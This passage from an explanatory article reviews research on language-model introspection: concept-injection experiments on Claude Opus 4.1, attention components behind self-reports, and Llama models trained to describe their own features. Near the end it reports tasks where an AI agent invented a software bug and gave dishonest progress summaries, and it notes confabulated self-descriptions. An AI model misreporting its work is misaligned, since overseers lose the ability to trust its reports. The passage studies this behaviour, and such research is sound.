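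Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the inserted concept in only about 20% of trials, even at the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never claimed to detect a concept. In one failed trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, then added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would produce a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier text. It must also have registered the state as its own before reporting it, since a pattern for "dust" could simply make it say "dust". To guard against both inference from earlier text and this direct effect, Lindsey counted only trials in which the model said it had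 detected something before it named the concept. Inserting concepts didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions. Lindsey concedes that the experiments provide only indirect evidence for the fourth requirement.

Opus 4.1 also described the inserted thoughts, for example as overly intense or as standing out unnaturally. Lindsey could verify only that the model had noticed something and named it correctly, and suspects the rest may be confabulated. The explanation given beforehand seems to have helped too. When Lindsey just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it showed signs of having noticed the insertion in only 2 of 50 trials.

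Gurnee and colleagues later found part of the mechanism behind such reports. In the layers where the J-space is active, they identified the 1% of attention components that seem most specialized in carrying its contents from one place in the text to another. Disabling these components reduced the rate at which a model reported an inserted concept from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen components did not reduce it.

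Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations just before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using its earlier activations, which someone reading only the transcript couldn't see. Its claim was still false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

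### Training models to describe their own activations

If models seldom report their internal states accurately without help, training might make their reports more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took features from the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B and trained several models to describe what kind of text activates each one. For example, a model might describe a feature that responds to Tokyo, Paris and New York as "city names". The researchers asked about each feature by replacing a word in the question with the feature's activation pattern.

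The table compares Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features with those of other models. The middle column gives a score from 0 to 100 for how closely descriptions of new features matched existing labels. The last column gives the correlation between the activity predicted from a description and the real activity, using complete activations, which the models had not trained on.

| Source of the description | Match with labels | Prediction of activity |
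|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the same model | 76.2 | .50 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | .49 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another developer | 70.3 | .21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger | 63.9 | .13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations | 74.1 | .34 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | .39 |

Li and colleagues see this as evidence of privileged access, since Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than a much larger model did. But its close relative did just as well, even though the features weren't its own. The advantage may come from architecture and shared training, which lead related models to store information in similar forms. The larger model's results fit this explanation. Its score in the last column rose from .13 to .34 when the researchers trained a conversion beforehand between the two models' ways of storing information as numbers.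 It still fell short of .50, perhaps only because the conversion was imperfect.

The training labels were also imperfect. An automated procedure produced them, and they predicted the features' real activity with a correlation of only .43. A model can learn to reproduce such labels, including their mistakes.

A natural-language autoencoder doesn't need labels. One part turns an activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, so a description that omits too much gives a poor reconstruction. Gurnee and colleagues note that such methods can express relationships that the lens can't, since it only lists single words. But they require more computation and are more likely to include claims with no basis in the activation.

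Even a perfect description of an activation may not explain an answer. Suppose Claude 3.5 Haiku had correctly reported that a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active while it added 36 and 59. It would have identified one of its internal states without explaining how that state contributed to the answer, 95, or that another route supplied the size of the sum. Li and colleagues came closer to explaining answers by also training models to predict how an answer would change if someone altered an activation or removed part of the question, such as a hint. Models again had an advantage when predicting their own behavior. Knowing that a hint changed an answer still doesn't tell us the steps by which the hint changed it.

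Training a model to explain itself may also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections about honesty and other principles when someone interrupted its work. They then placed it partway through tasks in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress summary without mentioning reflection. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. Suppressing the related words in its J-space raised the score to 0.22. The training had covered only what the model would say if interrupted, yet it also changed its behavior without interruption. Researchers who train a model to report its steps would therefore need to check that it still does the task the same way, as they would for a person thinking aloud.
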